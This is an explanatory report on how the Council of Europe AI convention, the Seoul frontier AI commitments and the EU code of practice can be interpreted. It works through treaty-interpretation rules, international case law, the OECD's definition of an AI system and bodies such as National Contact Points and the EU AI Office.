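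States have a motive to blur the difference between interpretative declarations and reservations. Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who served as expert consultant when states negotiated the Vienna Convention, warned that a state usually made an interpretative declaration to avoid the law on reservations. A later International Law Commission report records his remark. Under the guide, if a state agrees to be bound only on condition that its own reading is correct, the rules on reservations apply to its statement.

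Other states can approve a declaration, oppose it, or treat it as a reservation despite its label. Anyone interpreting the treaty should consider their approval or opposition along with the declaration itself. A state that disagrees should therefore say so, even though its silence would not count as approval.

These rules don't apply to the Seoul commitments, but the organisers of a voluntary text could borrow the practice by asking each company to publish, on the day it signs, how it interprets the most important clauses. This would reveal some differences before anyone relied on the promise. Companies might also use their statements to weaken the promise, so the text should specify whether a company's statement can change its duties and whether silence from the others counts as consent.

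### The convention's clause on private companies

Article 3 of the AI convention contains its most contested compromise. Each state must apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time.

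Negotiators added this choice later. The draft published in June 2022 covered AI activities by both public and private actors, but that wording was gone from the next major draft, in July 2023. Some critics blame the United States, which took part as an observer, but the negotiating positions are confidential, so the public record doesn't show who insisted on the change. Some compromise was needed because the Council of Europe wanted a treaty with global reach, and the negotiating states ranged from EU members preparing a detailed AI law to countries with no comparable law. The explanatory report also cites the diversity of their legal systems as a reason for flexibility. The United States and the EU both signed the treaty on the first day.

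PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the Council's AI treaty to cover private actors. It regretted that the final draft did not cover them to the same extent as public ones. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, from the American advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), describes this difference as a potentially significant loophole. PACE also considered companies' self-regulation inadequate, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). It asked member states to apply the treaty to companies in full, according to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*.

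The duty to address private-sector risks is binding, and the explanatory report says that acknowledging the risks is not enough. But it also says that "other appropriate measures" may be voluntary, so a government could point to something like the White House commitments, on which sixteen companies scored an average of 53 per cent. Another party could reply that measures companies keep so unevenly are not "appropriate", and the text does not clearly settle the question. The critics have a good case here, but a weaker one if they assume that the stricter-sounding option guarantees much more. A state that applies the convention's principles to companies can still rely on existing laws and decide how to balance competing interests.

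Only three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration by October 2026. The other 18, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, can wait until they ratify. Norway declared in a single sentence, on the day the treaty opened for signature, that it would apply the principles. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any.

The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, and added that other EU law may contribute. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) approved the declaration on the EU's behalf. It says that the scope and content of the convention and the Act coincide "to a large extent". This wording leaves room for disagreement about where they do not coincide.

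For example, a tool that ranks prospective tenants for private landlords is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, unless it amounts to credit scoring. If the tool ranked disabled applicants lower, the two anti-discrimination directives mentioned in the decision would not cover it, because one covers race in housing and the other covers disability only at work. Data protection law might help in some cases. If it didn't, one reader could say that the EU had kept its commitment, because it promised to act through its own laws. Another could say that the EU had promised to apply the convention's principles, which include equality, and that its laws had failed to do so.

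Under the Commission's guide, these declarations are neither reservations nor interpretative declarations, because each picks one of the options the convention offers. Overheid.nl's Dutch Treaty Database nevertheless records the EU's and Ukraine's as an "added reservation". That label could mislead a reader, because the convention allows only one reservation, for federal states. Other parties have no reason to object to Ukraine's choice itself, but they can still question whether its measures are good enough.

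Other parties can't yet easily tell what Ukraine has promised to do, because its declaration repeats the treaty's own words. The drafters could have required each state to name its measures and say when they would take effect. Ukraine could still have chosen the same option, and other parties would know which measures to expect and when.

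## How to settle a meaning after signature

Suppose Ukraine ratifies the AI convention and names a voluntary code for its technology companies as its "other appropriate measures". Norway, which chose to apply the convention's principles to companies, doubts that a voluntary code is enough. The two could propose an amendment, but it would take effect only after every party had accepted it. The parties can usually agree more quickly on what the existing words mean.

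### Articles 31 and 32, step by step

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to interpret a treaty. They apply as customary law even to states that never joined the Vienna Convention, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018). Norway and Ukraine could apply them to the code like this:

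1. Start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith. "Measures" ordinarily includes voluntary schemes as well as laws, and "appropriate" implies that the measure should suit the risk.
2. Read the words in context, which includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded it. Article 3 of the AI convention also requires each state to address private-sector risks in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose.
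3. Consider that purpose. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a code that companies ignore would do little for any of them.
4. Take into account what the parties have agreed since, either in a later agreement about the treaty's meaning or through the way they all apply it. Other rules of international law that bind them count too. The AI convention is not yet in force, so there is no practice under it.
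5. Turn to Article 32 for further evidence, such as the negotiating record. A reader may always use this to confirm an answer. It may determine the answer only if the earlier steps leave the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or produce a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Here, the negotiators dropped an early draft that covered public and private actors alike, which suggests that they meant the alternative to be a real one.

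On this reading Ukraine may rely on a voluntary code, but only if companies keep to it well enough to reduce the risks.

The steps are ordered for convenience and do not rank the evidence. The International Law Commission calls interpretation a "single combined operation", in which a reader weighs everything together. According to *Comment on the ILC Draft Conclusions on Subsequent Agreements and Subsequent Practice* (Kozłowski, 2021), a later agreement among the parties has the same weight within Article 31 as the treaty's original text. The parties can therefore do much to shape a treaty's meaning at step 4, and the Commission's thirteen conclusions of 2018 address how far they can go.

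The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) lists all the conclusions in an annex. They are not binding, though Kozłowski thinks a court may presume that they reflect the law until one side in a dispute shows otherwise.

### What counts as agreement

| | Subsequent agreement | Practice that shows agreement | Other practice |
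|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All parties | All parties, though some may only accept it | One or more parties |
| What it looks like | A common act, such as an exchange of letters | Separate acts that point to one reading | Any conduct in applying the treaty |
| Where it belongs | Article 31 | Article 31 | Article 32 |
| Must a reader consider it? | Yes | Yes | No, but a reader may |

Evidence that is not enough to prove a subsequent agreement can still count as practice. The International Law Commission's commentary (2022) gives the example of a claim that Canadian cattle farmers brought against the United States under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. The United States argued that separate acts by the three NAFTA governments amounted to a subsequent agreement. The tribunal found too little evidence of one, but held that the same acts were a practice that showed what the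 governments had agreed.

A subsequent agreement must concern the treaty's meaning or application, but it does not have to be legally binding, so a memorandum of understanding can be enough. Hong Kong's highest court refused to treat an immigration booklet as an agreement about the treaty on Hong Kong's handover. The booklet reflected the "common view" of British and Chinese officials, but its purpose was not to interpret or apply that treaty.

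Practice raises a similar problem, since states do many things that a treaty does not require. Many governments protect people who fall outside the Refugee Convention's definition of a refugee, but do not think the Convention obliges them to. Similarly, a government that pays for outside testing of AI models may want a local testing industry, so its spending would be weak evidence of what it thinks the AI convention requires.

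A difference in practice does not prove disagreement either, since a treaty may offer a choice, as Article 3 of the AI convention does.

### An island in the Chobe River

In 1890 Britain and Germany drew a colonial boundary along the main channel of the Chobe River in southern Africa. The river divides around a small island, and the treaty did not identify the main channel. A century later Botswana said it was the northern one, which would make the island Botswana's. Namibia said it was the southern one. Both relied on what officials and local people had done since 1890, and the International Court of Justice's *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999) considered four pieces of evidence:

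- In 1912 a British officer, Captain Eason, reported that the northern channel was the main one. The report stayed inside the British administration, and Germany apparently never saw it.
- Between 1947 and 1951 two local officials, one from each side, corresponded about the island. They agreed that the northern channel was the main one, but the two administrations never agreed on what followed for the boundary.
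- In 1985 a joint survey by Botswana and South Africa, which then controlled Namibia, also favoured the northern channel. South Africa did not accept the result as settling the boundary.
- For decades members of the Masubia people from the Namibian side had farmed the island.

None of this established an agreement. The Court held that the farming could do so only if the authorities on the Namibian side believed that the boundary ran along the southern channel, and the authorities on the other side were "fully aware of" the farming and accepted it as confirming that boundary. The Masubia came and went with the seasons, and the Court found no link between their farming and a territorial claim by the authorities.

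The Court decided the case mainly on the ordinary meaning of "main channel", looking at depth, width, flow and navigability. It chose the northern channel by eleven votes to four, according to the United Nations' *ICJ Finds That Kasikili/Sedudu Island Forms Part of Territory of Botswana* (1999). The Court still allowed Captain Eason's report to support a conclusion it had reached by other means.

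The two conditions are rightly demanding, since without them a state could lose territory because its neighbour's farmers had crossed a river and nobody had objected.

### Resolutions that some parties opposed

*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) concerned collective statements rather than conduct. The 1946 whaling convention lets a state authorise the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception for a programme that planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year. Australia argued that the exception was narrow, citing International Whaling Commission resolutions that discouraged lethal research.

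Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's. The International Court of Justice held that these were neither a subsequent agreement on the treaty's interpretation nor practice that established one. A majority cannot impose its interpretation of a treaty on the states it outvoted unless the treaty gives it that power.

Other resolutions and guidelines had passed by consensus, but they helped Australia less than it hoped. As the International Law Commission notes, they asked states to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible but did not restrict lethal methods to cases where no other method was available.

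Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four, because the programme's design was not reasonable in relation to its stated research aims. The Court also said that Japan had a duty to cooperate with the whaling body and should have given due regard to recommendations to assess non-lethal alternatives. So a state may have to consider a resolution seriously even if the resolution cannot settle a treaty's meaning.

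The same analysis would apply to the AI convention's Conference of the Parties. If it adopted a recommendation over Ukraine's objection, that recommendation could not be a subsequent agreement. A recommendation adopted by consensus could be one, but only to the extent that the parties agreed in substance on what the words mean.

### How to judge weight

The weight of an agreement or practice depends partly on how clear and specific it is. The European Court of Human Rights once accepted that European states were moving towards a consensus on protecting minorities, but did not find it concrete enough to guide a decision about where a Roma family could live. The weight of a practice also depends on whether and how states repeat it.

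Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have looked for practice that is "concordant, common and consistent". The International Law Commission finds this formula useful for deciding how much weight to give the practice, but rejects it as a minimum requirement. A single act can be enough if it shows that all the parties agree, though it rarely does.

*US – Clove Cigarettes*, which the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 2012, shows how effective a specific agreement can be. In 2009 the United States passed a ban on cigarettes with flavours such as clove, which took effect three months later. Indonesia, which exported clove cigarettes, complained. Under a WTO agreement on product rules, governments must leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a rule and enforcing it, so that foreign producers can adapt.

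Three months might well have been reasonable on the ordinary meaning of the words. But in Doha in 2001, ministers of the WTO's member states had agreed by consensus that the interval should normally be at least six months, unless waiting that long would be ineffective in fulfilling the rule's legitimate objectives. The Appellate Body treated this as a subsequent agreement, even though the ministers had not followed the WTO's procedure for authoritative interpretations. Once Indonesia had shown that the interval was too short, the United States had to justify it, and it lost on this point because it had not done so.

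The word "normally" made the Doha text easier to accept because governments kept their right to act faster in a real emergency. It also made the text easier to apply, since a government that wanted less time had to explain why. Signatories could clarify a vague AI promise in the same way. If they had promised outside testers "adequate access", they could later agree that this normally means at least 20 working days, and a company that allowed only two would have to give a reason.

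### When silence counts as acceptance

Not every party has to act for a practice to show agreement. Under the tenth conclusion, silence can count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction".

The classic example is the temple of Preah Vihear. In 1908 France, which then ruled Cambodia, gave Siam (now Thailand) maps that placed the temple in Cambodia. The boundary treaty set the border along a watershed, which Thailand argued placed the temple in Siam. Siam did not object to the maps for decades. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Siam had accepted the line on the maps, because France's claim was so clear that Siam should have responded within a reasonable time.

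Courts seldom treat a state's silence as acceptance of an interpretation. South Africa's silence about the 1985 river survey was not treated as acceptance, because the experts' work was only preparation for a political decision. WTO judges have held that a country does not accept another country's published court ruling merely by having access to it. They were more willing to infer acceptance when a state stayed silent after receiving formal notice of a practice or taking part in a forum that discussed it.

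An objection also has to respond directly to the conduct it disputes. In a dispute over islands in the Beagle Channel, Chile had publicly exercised authority over the islands with Argentina's knowledge. Argentina had published maps showing a different boundary, but the arbitrators held that this did not excuse it from responding to Chile's actions.

If Ukraine described its code at a meeting of the Conference of the Parties, Norway would be wise to state its doubts promptly. Norway's silence would be very weak evidence of agreement if Ukraine only posted the code on a ministry website.

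According to the International Law Commission, good faith normally prevents a state from simply disowning an interpretation it has accepted and on which others have come to rely. A clear objection reduces the significance of later practice, but earlier practice keeps its value.

### Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

Governments have a reason to call a change an interpretation, because an amendment often needs the approval of national parliaments, while an interpretation may need only a meeting of ministers.

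The law gives parties a lot of room to interpret a treaty. The seventh conclusion presumes that they mean to interpret it and not to amend it, and an interpretation may even go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. But the possibility of amending a treaty through practice alone "has not been generally recognized". The draft Vienna Convention contained an article that would have allowed such amendments, but states voted to delete it by 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars think the vote left the question open.

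Courts have since differed on whether an interpretation can modify a treaty obligation. WTO judges refuse to allow it. The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to do so on the death penalty, which Article 2 of the European Convention expressly permitted. By 2010 all but two member states had signed a protocol banning it in all circumstances, and states were consistently observing a moratorium. The Court found this "strongly indicative" that they had amended Article 2. The original words of Article 2 could not be read that way, whereas "reasonable interval" can be read to mean six months.

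A word's meaning can change without an amendment or a new agreement if the parties expected it to develop when they chose the word. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a right to navigate the San Juan River for *comercio*, or commerce. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that commerce now included carrying tourists. The term was generic and the treaty was meant to last a very long time, so the Court presumed that the parties had expected its meaning to change. "AI system" is probably a term of this kind, unlike "the tools available in 2021", which is tied to a date.

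The hardest cases arise when the parties reinterpret a promise that benefits someone else. NAFTA required each government to give foreign investors "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 a tribunal hearing a claim against Canada by Pope & Talbot, an American timber company, read this as a promise of fairness on top of the minimum that customary international law already guaranteed, which made it easier for investors to win.

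In July the trade ministers of Canada, Mexico and the United States rejected it in a note. They said the clause required no more than the customary minimum. The governments were then the defendants in several pending claims, including Pope & Talbot's.

Critics called the note a disguised amendment. Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice, objected in an opinion for another investor that the governments had intervened while cases were pending. The Pope & Talbot tribunal said in 2002 that, if it had to choose, it would call the note an amendment. It did not have to choose, because it found that Canada had breached even the lower standard.

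The governments replied that the treaty was theirs. All three had agreed, and NAFTA gave them the power to issue interpretations that bound tribunals. Another tribunal accepted this in 2003, reasoning that nobody could explain the parties' intentions with more authority than the parties themselves.

The governments have the better argument on meaning. The word "including" suggests that fair treatment is part of what international law requires, not an addition to it. Their argument on timing is weaker, because investors had brought claims without knowing that the defendants would settle the meaning while the cases were under way. The ministers could have answered much of that objection by applying the note only to new claims.

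### Company conduct is not state practice

Only the parties to a treaty can create subsequent practice under it. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had to consider settlements between Iran's central bank and American banks. The central bank's conduct counted as Iran's, but the American banks' conduct did not count as that of the United States because they were private.

OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is therefore not American practice under any treaty. However, once the AI convention is in force, a decision by the EU's AI Office to accept a company's safety framework could count as EU practice, because the EU applies the convention through the AI Act. A company's own conduct could also count as a state's practice if that state had authorised the company to carry out a public function under the convention.

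Outside monitors are in a similar position. The International Law Commission discusses a campaign group's Monitor that tracks how states apply the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. It treats such work as useful evidence of practice but warns that non-state bodies may have goals of their own. Work by METR and the Future of Life Institute is also useful evidence and should be read with the same caution.

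Applying these rules to the Seoul commitments by analogy, with the companies in the place of states, shows very little agreement. The twelve frameworks in METR's comparison all describe safeguards on deployment, but that does not show what the other eight signatories think the promise requires. Some of the twelve companies may also have described safeguards for reasons other than the promise, like governments that protect people outside the Refugee Convention.

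Silence is even weaker evidence of agreement. Siam's silence was meaningful because it stood to lose a temple by not objecting. When one AI company reads a promise loosely, the risk falls on the public, which did not sign it. The company's competitors may lose nothing by staying quiet, and may want to use the same reading later.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

A non-binding text can still acquire a settled meaning, and the best AI example comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its 2019 recommendation on AI included a definition of an AI system. In November 2023 the OECD's governing council revised it:

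| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| How the system works | Not stated | "Infers, from the input it receives", how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD changed its definition of an AI system because a poem written by a chatbot is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. This was more honest than publishing a note to explain that a chatbot predicts one word after another, so a poem is a series of predictions. Such a note would have stretched the meaning of "prediction", and it would have left "human-defined" in place for systems that pick up objectives from their training data. Changing the wording was also fairly easy, because an OECD recommendation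 needs no ratification. Drafters of voluntary texts seldom have the excuse that the NAFTA governments had for presenting an amendment as an interpretation.

In March 2024 the OECD added an explanatory memorandum that goes through its definition of an AI system term by term, with examples. The memorandum is close to a recorded common understanding, though it is not part of the definition.

Lawmakers then took up the OECD's wording. The AI convention uses it almost unchanged, and the EU's AI Act follows it closely. Colorado and California used much of it in laws they passed in 2024. The OECD deserves only part of the credit, because the European Parliament was working on the same problem at the same time and had already put "explicit or implicit objectives" in its own draft in June 2023.

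One drawback of copying is that the copy does not change when the original does. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had adopted the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly, and the OECD's revision did not update the Act.

Shared wording has not removed every difference in interpretation either. The OECD's memorandum gives a driving system with a rule to stop at a red light as an example of a system whose objective is implicit in its rules. A recital in the AI Act says that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A car controller consisting entirely of such rules looks like an AI system under the memorandum but not under the recital. The two texts are consistent if the car first has to infer from a camera image that the light is red, but they would still conflict over a controller that receives a radio signal from the traffic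 light.

The OECD memorandum could not settle the meaning of the AI convention's definition. It came out two months before the Council of Europe adopted the convention, so it cannot be a subsequent agreement, and the OECD's members are not the same states as the convention's signatories. It is still useful background, because the convention's explanatory report refers readers to it. It would have much more authority if the Conference of the Parties endorsed it by consensus as an explanation of the convention's definition.

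### What the Seoul signatories could borrow

The Seoul companies have no council to revise their text, but they could record a common understanding of a disputed phrase. For the promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", an entry might read:

> To meet this promise, a framework must name at least one severe risk, set a threshold for it and state what the company will do when a model reaches that threshold. A general account of company governance is not enough. This understanding applies to frameworks published or revised after 1 March 2027. The companies and governments that accept it are listed below, with the date each accepted.

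IBM's governance summary would probably fail this test, while Samsung's on-device framework would need a closer look. Who accepts the entry matters as much as its wording. If fourteen companies accepted it and six did not, it would show how those fourteen read the promise, but it could not bind the other six, just as the whaling resolutions could not bind Japan.

The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, should also have to accept each entry. Companies that reinterpret their own promises are in much the same position as the NAFTA governments, because other people benefit from the promises and the companies may save money by narrowing them.

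Companies' actions would be better evidence of what a commitment means if companies explicitly linked the two. For example, a company that delays a model could state which commitment it was applying and how it interpreted the wording. Over several releases, outsiders could then see whether companies were converging on one interpretation or just happened to be doing similar things.

Objections need a procedure, since companies have little reason to volunteer them. A signatory that adopts a new reading could notify the other signatories and the host governments, which would have 60 days to reply in public. Silence might reasonably count as acceptance of a stricter reading that a company applies only to itself, but it should not count as acceptance of a looser one, at least where the danger crosses borders and is irreversible. Host governments should have to reply to those looser readings, whether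 or not they object.

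## How to choose who interprets the text

If Norway and Ukraine still disagree about Ukraine's code after every letter and meeting, the dispute will stay unresolved unless someone else decides what the words mean. Signatories can prepare for this by naming a body or procedure to interpret the text. If they agree in advance to accept its readings, they are authoritative interpretations. Most bodies that interpret international texts have less power than that, but governments and courts often follow their readings anyway.

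| Interpreter | Who appoints it | Who may ask | Does the answer bind? | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signatories together, as in a Conference of the Parties | Each sends its own representative | Signatories | Only if all agree or the text says so | At the next meeting, at best |
| A court, such as the EU Court of Justice | Governments | Parties to a case, and national courts | Yes | Usually more than a year |
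| An expert treaty body, such as the UN Human Rights Committee | States elect the experts | Individuals, if their state allows complaints | No | Often years |
| A regulator, such as the EU AI Office | The European Commission | Companies, informally | Its guidance doesn't, but a fine does | No fixed time |
| A mediator, such as a National Contact Point | A national government | Any interested person or group | No | 883 days on average in 2025 |
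| Each signatory for itself | Itself | Nobody outside has a right to | Only as far as it chooses | At once |

The quickest interpreter is also the least independent, and a company can reach the most authoritative one only through a lawsuit.

Drafters tend to neglect who may ask for an interpretation. Suppose a multinational company's AI tool ranks a disabled applicant last for a flat. The applicant has no right to put a question to the Conference of the Parties, even if the landlord's country has carried out the AI convention badly. But the applicant could complain about the company to a National Contact Point.

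### The Conference of the Parties

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves its interpretation mainly to the states that join it. Under Article 23, the Conference of the Parties may make specific recommendations on interpretation, examine the effects of declarations and help settle disputes amicably. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks, so Norway could not force a meeting about Ukraine's code on its own.

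The Conference's recommendations are not binding, but its members represent governments, and the International Law Commission treats such a body's output as the practice of the states themselves. A recommendation adopted by consensus can therefore count as a subsequent agreement, whereas a panel of professors could not produce one by itself.

The weakness is that Ukraine would help judge its own measures and could block a consensus against them. Once the convention is in force, the parties will have twelve months to agree on rules of procedure. Those rules could let a single party put a question on the agenda and outside groups submit cases. Article 23 already allows public hearings.

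### Expert bodies and Conclusion 13

Many human rights treaties have a committee of experts who take no instructions from governments. The committees review states' reports and consider individual complaints. They also publish general comments, which explain how a committee interprets part of its treaty. Lawyers disagree about how much legal weight these comments carry.

Conclusion 13 of the International Law Commission's conclusions on treaty interpretation deals with committees set up by treaties. The effect of a committee's statement depends first on the treaty, and a statement the treaty calls "views" or "recommendations" is usually not binding. The statement cannot itself be a subsequent agreement or subsequent practice, because the committee is not a party to the treaty. But it can lead the parties to an agreement or refer to one they have already reached.

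In a 2008 draft of its general comment 33, the UN Human Rights Committee claimed that its body of decisions, or states' acquiescence in them, could count as subsequent practice. The United States and some other governments objected, and the Committee dropped the passage.

The right to water shows how a comment can gain force more slowly. In 2002 another UN committee read a human right to water into a treaty on economic and social rights that does not mention one. In 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted the committee's definition almost word for word, without a vote. That may show that the treaty's parties agree on the reading, but only if each of them accepted it when letting the resolution pass. The United States dissociated itself from the paragraph containing the definition, saying the wording came from UN experts, not an international agreement. But it has never ratified the treaty, so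 its objection does not by itself rule out agreement among the parties.

Conclusion 13 also says that nobody should presume a state accepts a committee's reading just because the state stayed silent. Committees publish a great deal, and governments cannot be expected to answer all of it. A state may still have a duty to respond when a committee addresses a finding to it directly.

Courts have given these statements very different weight. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, ruling on Congo's expulsion of the Guinean businessman Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, said it was not obliged to follow the Human Rights Committee's interpretation but should give it "great weight" for the sake of clarity and consistency. A South African court has said that general comments have "authoritative status". Britain's House of Lords relied on expert bodies in 2005 when it excluded evidence obtained by torture,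 but a year later it gave one such body's statement "no value".

The International Court's approach is the most sensible of these. It gives weight to the Committee's interpretations because the Committee has a record of decided cases and the task of supervising the treaty, but it leaves judges free to disagree. Some expert bodies get things wrong, or at least lose the support of the governments they advise. Several states, for example, rejected the International Narcotics Control Board's objections to safe injection rooms, saying that it read the drug treaties too rigidly and had exceeded its mandate.

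Expert committees have so far said little about AI. *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Lane, 2022) reviewed 99 laws, guidelines and other initiatives and found very few authoritative international interpretations of how human rights law applies to AI. The 2021 general comment on the digital environment by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child mentions AI only once.

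An expert panel for the Seoul commitments would likewise have to decide cases and give reasons before its interpretations carried weight. The rule about silence would also apply. If Cohere ignored the panel's general paper on "severe risks", that would not count as acceptance, but if the panel wrote to Cohere about the company's own framework, it could fairly expect a reply.

### National Contact Points

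The largest working example of non-binding case handling is the network of National Contact Points, government offices in 52 countries that hear complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. The guidelines are recommendations from governments to businesses. Companies don't sign them, so a company can't avoid a complaint by withholding its signature, but it can refuse to take part in the process.

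Anyone may complain about a company that operates in or from one of the 52 countries. The office first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers to bring the two sides together, usually through mediation. It then publishes a final statement, often with recommendations, and is supposed to check later whether the company has followed them. Some offices also issue a determination of whether the company observed the guidelines.

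The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) gives the figures for 2025:

| Cases in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 120 |
| Closed | 56 |
| Closed without acceptance | 26 |
| Concluded after acceptance | 30 |
| Concluded with an agreement | 7 |
| Concluded with a determination against the company | 7 |

The number of new complaints was more than double the previous record, mainly because individuals submitted 71 per cent of them. Complaints from individuals are also the least likely to pass the first stage. Among the cases closed in 2025, the offices accepted 39 per cent of those from individuals and 86 per cent of those from NGOs.

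Mediation took place in twelve of the accepted cases (40 per cent) and led to agreement in three of them. The other four agreements presumably came about some other way. The success rate for mediation was therefore 25 per cent, down from 73 per cent in 2023. The fall may be partly due to more reluctant companies taking part, since a company's refusal to engage explained 59 per cent of the failures to agree in 2024 but only 39 per cent in 2025.

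A complaint against Uber shows what such an office can add when mediation fails. An alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office in April 2021, and when the two sides could not agree on terms for mediation, the office examined the issues anyway. Under the guidelines, companies should engage meaningfully with the people they affect, which the office took to require two-way communication, with drivers involved in decisions about their work. It found that Uber had fallen short of this and that its practices for blocking drivers did not meet the guidelines' requirements on transparency, non-discrimination and grievance procedures, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions. Other platforms can now see how one government office interprets the guidelines, but the findings came in May 2025, four years after the complaint.

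The average case in 2025 took 883 days, six months less than in 2024 but still about twice the indicative 12 to 14 months. Follow-up is also weak. The offices planned it for sixteen of the cases they concluded in 2024, but reported on only six cases in 2025. In two of those six, the company had carried out all the recommendations, and in another two it had carried out none. In the other two, the office recorded what each side said and drew no conclusion.

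*State of Remedy 2025* (2026), by OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that tracks complaints, concludes that voluntary standards are not enough and that governments need to pass binding rules. That is a strong objection for someone who wants compensation, but it matters less for interpretation, because a published reading is useful to others even if nobody can enforce it. The group's criticism that the offices perform unequally points to a bigger problem for interpretation. Only seven offices issued determinations in cases closed over the past three years, so whether anyone learns what the guidelines mean depends heavily on the country.

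For AI, the network's main attraction is that it can examine companies from countries that have not adopted the guidelines. China has not adopted them, but the French office examined Shein, a fast-fashion retailer founded in China, because it sells in France. The office found several breaches, which Shein disputed. A complaint about a Chinese AI company that operates in France could be brought in the same way. In 2026, the OECD adopted guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, which gives the offices a more specific text to apply.

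### The EU code of practice

The EU has the most developed system for interpreting an AI commitment. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the EU's code of practice. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Model providers could therefore argue for their preferred wording but did not have the final say.

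They then had to decide whether to sign:

| Position | Companies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | The Commission mainly checks that they follow the code |
| Signed safety and security only | xAI | It must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means |
| Refused to sign | Meta | It must show all its compliance by other means |

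The number of signatories has fallen since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the European Commission's list.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice was partly a dispute about interpretation. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the scope of the AI Act. According to Outlook Business (2025), xAI agreed to the safety chapter but considered the other two harmful, and partial acceptance of this kind at least shows everyone where a company disagrees.

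The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's main concepts in July 2025, eight days after the code. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which is hard to apply to a particular model, so the guidelines supply a working test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computing power went into it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says that they reflect its interpretation and will guide enforcement.

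Newer questions go to the taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs. In July 2026 the taskforce discussed clauses that let a company relax its limits if a competitor releases something unsafe. OpenAI reserves a right of this kind, though the Seoul commitments have no such exception. The AI Office told the signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

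That answer rejects the loosest reading of the code, under which any rival's release would be reason enough. It rules out little else, since a company could call every dangerous release by a competitor exceptional. Even so, the answer came without a lawsuit or formal complaint, and no other text in this field has anyone who could give one like it.

The EU treaties make the Court of Justice the final interpreter of EU law, so that a law means the same thing in all 27 member states. The Court's role also matters for fairness, because the Commission writes the guidelines, investigates companies and fines them. A company that disputes a fine needs a judge who has done none of these.

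Suppose the AI Office decides that a company relaxed its safeguards too readily after a rival's release, and the Commission fines it. The company could challenge the fine in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges would interpret the Act themselves and could disagree with the guidelines. They could also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. National courts can also refer questions about the Act to the Court of Justice when a case depends on the answer.

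A company that objects to the guidelines usually has to wait for a decision against it before it can sue, because the guidelines are not binding. Companies may therefore follow the Commission's reading for years before a judge reviews it. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines in light of the Court's rulings.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million.

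The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. A regulation of July 2026 sets out how formal proceedings work. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

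Other parts of the Act apply on different dates. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content apply from 2 December 2026. The EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

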